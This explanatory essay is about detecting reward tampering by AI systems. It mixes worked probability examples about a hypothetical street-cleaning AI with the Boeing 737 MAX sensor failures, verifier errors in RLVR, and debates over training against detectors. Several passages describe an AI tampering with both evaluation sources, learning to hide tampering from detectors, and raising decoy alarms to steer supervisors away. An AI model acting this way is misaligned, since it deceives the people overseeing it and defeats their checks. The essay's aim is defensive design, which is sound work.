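A 9% chance of tampering can justify withholding the reward before there is proof. Suppose that rewarding a tampered rating does 50 units of damage, because it teaches the AI that tampering works, while withholding a reward does 2 units by slowing learning. Giving the reward then does an expected 0.09 × 50 = 4.5 units of damage, more than twice as much as withholding it. Over the 100 alarms, the city would expect 450 units of damage from giving the reward every time and 200 from withholding it every time. Withholding is better whenever the chance of tampering exceeds 2/50, or 4%.

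A more drastic response needs better evidence. Suppose leaving a tampering AI in service would also cause a loss of 50 units, and replacing it with an earlier copy causes a loss of 30. Replacement is then worthwhile only if the chance of tampering exceeds 60%, and an alarm alone doesn't raise it nearly that high.

Two cheap checks can help the city distinguish tampering from a faulty evaluator. If the supervisor's count is accurate, it will agree with the camera in 36 of the 100 cases, namely the 27 with a faulty evaluator and the 9 with tampering. The city then tests the evaluator on a patch with a known amount of litter. If this test exposes 90% of faulty evaluators, about 2.7 of the 27 will pass. The evaluator will also pass in all 9 tampering cases if the tampering is in the scene or the database and not in the device.

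| Evidence so far | Chance of tampering | Withhold the reward? | Replace the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | No | No |
| An alarm | 9% | Yes | No |
| The supervisor's count agrees with the camera | 25% | Yes | No |
| The evaluator also passes its test | 77% | Yes | Yes |

The least certain number in this calculation is the 10 street-weeks with tampering. The city can count broken cameras, but the frequency of tampering depends on what the AI has learned and what it can reach. If tampering occurred in only one street-week in 10,000, an alarm would mean a 1% chance of tampering, and it would be better to give the reward. The two options break even at about four street-weeks in 10,000. The city should also keep a case open after finding a fault, since somebody may have broken the camera to provide an innocent explanation.

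### The Boeing 737 MAX acted on one sensor

In both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software acted on a false reading from one sensor without comparing it with the other, though nobody had tampered with the sensors. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes the redesign it approved afterwards, while the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how the original design came about. Neither source is neutral, since the FAA was reviewing an aircraft it had certified itself, and the committee's Democratic staff wrote a report that blames both Boeing and the FAA.

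The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they sit higher and further forward. Near a stall or in a tight turn, this makes the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moves the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down, so that the column feels heavier. It works only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

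The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight, alternating between flights. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have. The pilots could counter this with a switch on the control wheel, but according to the FAA, MCAS reset when they released the switch and pushed again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser from its current position, so the commands added up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone.

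Boeing had also redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees per command, instead of the original 0.6, and to work at lower speeds. An earlier version, on a US Air Force tanker, used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

Engineers at Boeing noticed the weakness, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, though in both crashes it kept running. A week after that exchange, a review meeting concluded that no redesign was needed.

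Boeing relied on the pilots instead, assuming they would recognise an unwanted MCAS command within four seconds, as they would a familiar fault called a runaway stabiliser. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". A bad sensor also sets off several other warnings at once, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found that Boeing had not examined how this combination would affect a crew's response. In effect, Boeing used the last rule in the table of options, handing over to a person, without first establishing that the person could cope.

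### A warning that most of the aircraft didn't have

The Boeing 737 MAX was supposed to show its pilots the message AOA DISAGREE when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack dial, and fewer than 20% had one.

A repair had caused the defect. In 2015, Boeing asked its software supplier to fix an unrelated problem in which the warning could appear when one sensor was sending no valid data. The supplier changed the software to check that the dial was on the display before showing the warning. Boeing confirmed that the original problem was gone and accepted the change. Nobody noticed that the warning no longer worked without the dial. A city that repairs its alarm should likewise repeat all the old tests, not only the one that failed.

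Boeing discovered the defect in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX, and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. The company prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later, the manual it supplied to Lion Air still described the warning as working. By the time of the first crash, about 200 aircraft were flying without the warning. Boeing and the FAA said it wasn't critical to safety. The Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence left the crew less able to understand what was happening.

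The day before the Lion Air crash, technicians in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left sensor with a refurbished one that was off by 21 degrees. The installation test didn't reveal the error. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and several warnings appeared. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely.

The captain reported a problem, but the log entry didn't mention that the stall warning had run throughout the flight or that the crew had switched off the motor. After landing, the crew switched the motor back on, and the aircraft flew again the next morning with the same sensor. Under the five steps, the crew had limited the consequences well, but the record was incomplete and the aircraft returned to service without a test that found the cause.

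The FAA again relied on pilots at first. On 7 November 2018 it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if MCAS malfunctioned, while Boeing worked on the software. Four months later the second aircraft crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, once flight data and wreckage suggested a link between the accidents. It could safely stop flights before takeoff, an option that pilots already in the air didn't have.

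### How the redesign handles a disagreement

If the two sensors' readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the new software switches off MCAS and the related speed-trim function for the rest of the flight. According to the FAA, Boeing based this threshold on the sensors' tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage, so it serves the same purpose as the city's measurements of honest noise. When the readings are closer than that, the software uses the middle value of the two readings and its own previous result, which reduces the effect of small oscillations in one sensor.

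With only two sensors, the software can't determine which one is wrong when they disagree, so it switches MCAS off. This is acceptable because MCAS matters only in conditions that an airliner rarely meets. If a sensor has a broken circuit, the computer can detect the failure, and MCAS continues with the other sensor. Nothing checks that sensor for the rest of the flight, but the FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

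Boeing also limited what MCAS can do when its information is wrong. It now moves the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, and only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. Using the trim switch no longer resets it. It also switches off before the stabiliser moves so far that the pilots can't control the nose with the column alone. These limits would still help if both sensors stuck at the same wrong angle, which the comparison would miss.

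The warning about disagreeing sensors now works on every MAX, and it still appears when the sensors differ by 10 degrees for 10 seconds. The software can switch off a rarely needed function at a smaller disagreement because doing so does little harm, whereas a message takes up the pilots' attention. Before an aircraft could return to service, its operator also had to hold each sensor's vane at a known angle with a special fixture and check the reading.

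### Choosing a reward when two scores conflict

When an AI learns from its ratings, the city also has to decide how to handle a disputed case in training. It could discard the case, use the lower score, or use the lower score minus a penalty, here half the gap between the two scores. The table compares these rules with trusting the evaluator.

| Street | Evaluator / camera | Evaluator only | Discard conflicts | Lower score | Lower score with penalty |
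|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, both sources working | 80 / 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Clean, faulty camera | 80 / 40 | 80 | None | 40 | 20 |
| Dirty, no tampering | 50 / 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Dirty, evaluator tampered with | 90 / 50 | 90 | None | 50 | 30 |
| Dirty, both tampered with | 90 / 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Discarding conflicting ratings is the fairest rule for faults, because it doesn't penalize the AI for a broken camera. But an AI that can cause a conflict can use it to hide bad results. If three streets score 80, 80 and 50, the average is 70, and a conflict on the third street raises it to 80. Discarding also removes the streets that are hardest to measure. If streets with trees produce most of the conflicts, the AI will learn little about cleaning them.

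Using the lower score removes the benefit of tampering with one source, since the dirty street scores 50 either way. It also makes honest ratings slightly too low. If both scores have independent errors of 3.5 points, the lower one is about 2 points below the true value on average, and the gap is larger on streets where the scores are noisier. The AI may then neglect those streets.

The penalty makes tampering with one source worse than leaving it alone, with a reward of 30 instead of 50. It also makes ordinary noise lower the reward by about 2 more points on average, unless the city ignores small gaps. And it gives the AI a reason to tamper even when it has done its job. On the clean street with the faulty camera, editing the camera's score to 80 would raise the reward from 20 to 80.

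A better rule, if the city can manage the visits, is to hold the case until a supervisor has visited and then train the AI on the supervisor's count. A hundred alarms in 50 weeks requires only two visits a week. A developer whose AI produces millions of answers can't check every conflict this way, so it has to use one of the automatic rules or check a sample.

None of the four rules changes the last row, where the AI tampers with both sources and earns 90, more than it would for cleaning the street.

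### What one verifier cannot reveal

Developers often train language models with an automatic *verifier*, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, examine what happens when such a verifier accepts some wrong answers. They assume that it never rejects a correct one. If p is the share of answers that it accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, then the share of correct answers is

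p(1 − q).

The reward depends only on the share of answers that are accepted. If that share rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 50% to 65%, the reward improves, but accepted correct answers fall from 30% to 24.5% of all answers. Accepted wrong answers can also reinforce themselves, because they influence the next update in proportion to their share. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, training improved correctness when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

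They then prove that the training record can't expose the problem. The proof compares two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training runs identically and leaves the same record. Any alarm based only on that record will go off equally often in both worlds. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. This is a worst-case result, like the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues. Someone who knows the subject can often spot a wrong answer by reading it, but their knowledge is a second source, separate from the training record.

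The proposed remedy is to *audit* some accepted answers, or check whether they are really correct. The method lowers the probability of the wrong answers that the audits find, but leaves out any part of that change that would slow the rise in acceptance. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so if total acceptance keeps rising as before while wrong accepted answers become rarer, correct ones must become more common.

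One test of this used a small, half-billion-parameter language model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong before them, so the model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a quarter of them.

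Auditing only a quarter caused little loss, which is encouraging for anyone with few supervisors. But the task was artificial and had one obvious way to cheat, and the audits were always right. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the audits cover every kind of wrong answer the model gives, so a rare trick that no audit has found could still spread.

Other researchers have seen the same pattern in less artificial settings. According to Moya and colleagues, Helff and others found in 2026 that models asked to infer a general rule from examples often listed each example's label instead, and the verifier accepted these answers. Khalifa and others found in the same year that reinforcement learning can amplify ways of cheating that a model learned in earlier training.

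Several verifiers may do better than one. A *reward ensemble* combines the scores of several trained graders, for instance by taking the lowest. Moya and colleagues cite 2024 research by Eisenstein and others, which concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". This may be because, as in the beta-factor model, adding graders doesn't remove the errors they all share, and training then favours the answers that benefit from those errors.

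### Does training against a detector teach honesty?

A developer with a working detector will want to use it in training by lowering the reward whenever it signals tampering. Researchers disagree about whether this makes an AI more honest or only harder to catch.

The case for penalizing an AI during training when the sources conflict is that training can weaken tampering like any other habit. An AI that loses reward every time it alters one source has little chance to discover that altering both would earn more reward. Some evidence supports this. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, training a model not to flatter also made it tamper with its reward much less often. Moya and colleagues used their audits as a detector in training and measured the improvement by true correctness, so the model hadn't merely learned to satisfy the verifier.

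The case against penalising conflicts is that the penalty affects only the tampering that the detector can see. If an AI tries 1,000 kinds of tampering during training and 990 of them make the sources disagree, the penalty makes those 990 rarer. The other 10 still earn the full reward, so training makes them more common. Eventually the alarms stop, just as they would if the AI had become honest. Roger and colleagues warned that an AI penalised for conflicts would tend either to succeed honestly or to tamper completely. The title of a 2025 paper by Baker and others, which Moya and colleagues cite, refers to the "risks of promoting obfuscation" when developers monitor models' reasoning.

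Much of the dispute is about what the detector measures. An audit checks whether an answer is correct, and an AI that can't predict which answers will be audited can reliably pass only by answering correctly. Comparing two sources shows only whether they agree, and the AI can make them agree without cleaning anything. Training on audits is therefore much safer than training on agreement. The rest of the dispute is about whether the AI can find a way to alter both sources. If it can't, the penalty does little harm and probably some good, but if it can, the penalty removes the easy kinds of tampering and leaves the kind that is hardest to detect.

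A reasonable compromise is to train on audits and keep at least one other detector out of training. When that detector signals tampering, the developer stops and investigates but doesn't adjust the reward. Retraining until the detector no longer signals tampering is also a way of training against it. Suppose 90% of retrained versions tamper, and the detector misses a tenth of those and never flags honest ones. Of every 100 versions, 9 that tamper and 10 honest ones pass, so a version that passes still has a 47% chance of tampering. Before retraining again, the developer has to find out why so many versions tamper.

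### False alarms on purpose, and alarms that nobody answers

Any response to an alarm gives someone a reason to cause one. If the city's rule is to stop the robots when an alarm goes off, a person who wants them off the streets can put a sticker over a camera. If supervisors visit the streets with alarms, an AI can set off alarms on clean streets to keep them away from a dirty one. Suppose the AI adds 20 false alarms to one real one, and the supervisors choose five of the 21 at random to visit each day. They then have a 24% chance of reaching the dirty street that day.

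The city can make this less attractive. If an alarm affects only the street concerned, a sticker doesn't stop the whole service. If the other 15 visits stay random no matter how many alarms come in, the alarms can't use up all the supervisors' time. In a city that expects two alarms a week, 21 in one morning are also a sign that something is wrong. The supervisors should first look for what those streets have in common, such as a network link, a technician or a password.

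Even without any trickery, people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. This *alarm fatigue* can cancel the benefit of a sensitive detector. If the alarm detects 90% of tampering but staff investigate only half of the alarms, they will find 45% of the tampering. If a higher threshold halves the number of alarms and lowers detection to 80%, and staff then investigate 90% of the alarms, they will find 72%. The city should therefore measure how often staff investigate alarms as well as how often the alarm detects tampering, for example by staging a case of tampering every month and recording what staff do.

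It also helps to combine warnings that share a cause into one alarm. On the Lion Air flight before the crash, a single bad sensor triggered the stall warning and warnings about airspeed, altitude and control forces, none of which identified the sensor. If one camera covers three streets, its failure should appear as a single alarm about the camera, with the three streets listed under it.

But reducing false alarms can also make a check miss real errors. The redesigned MAX has two flight computers that check each other's stabiliser commands. According to the FAA, a warning light came on in flight tests because the two were working from slightly different data. To reduce such false alarms, Boeing aligned their calculations more closely, and the standby computer now uses the same input data as the active one. The comparison can still reveal a fault in a computer, but not an error in the data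 that both receive, so the aircraft also needs a separate comparison of its sensors. The city would face the same trade-off if it stopped its alarms by giving the evaluator and the cameras the same images.

Staff should be able to silence an alarm without hiding the problem. After the software on the MAX switches MCAS off, the pilots can press a button to clear the main caution light, but a second light stays on for the rest of the flight, and the aircraft records the fault for the mechanics. The city can similarly let a supervisor mute an alarm for a day but keep the street on a list of open cases until staff record a cause and a test is passed.
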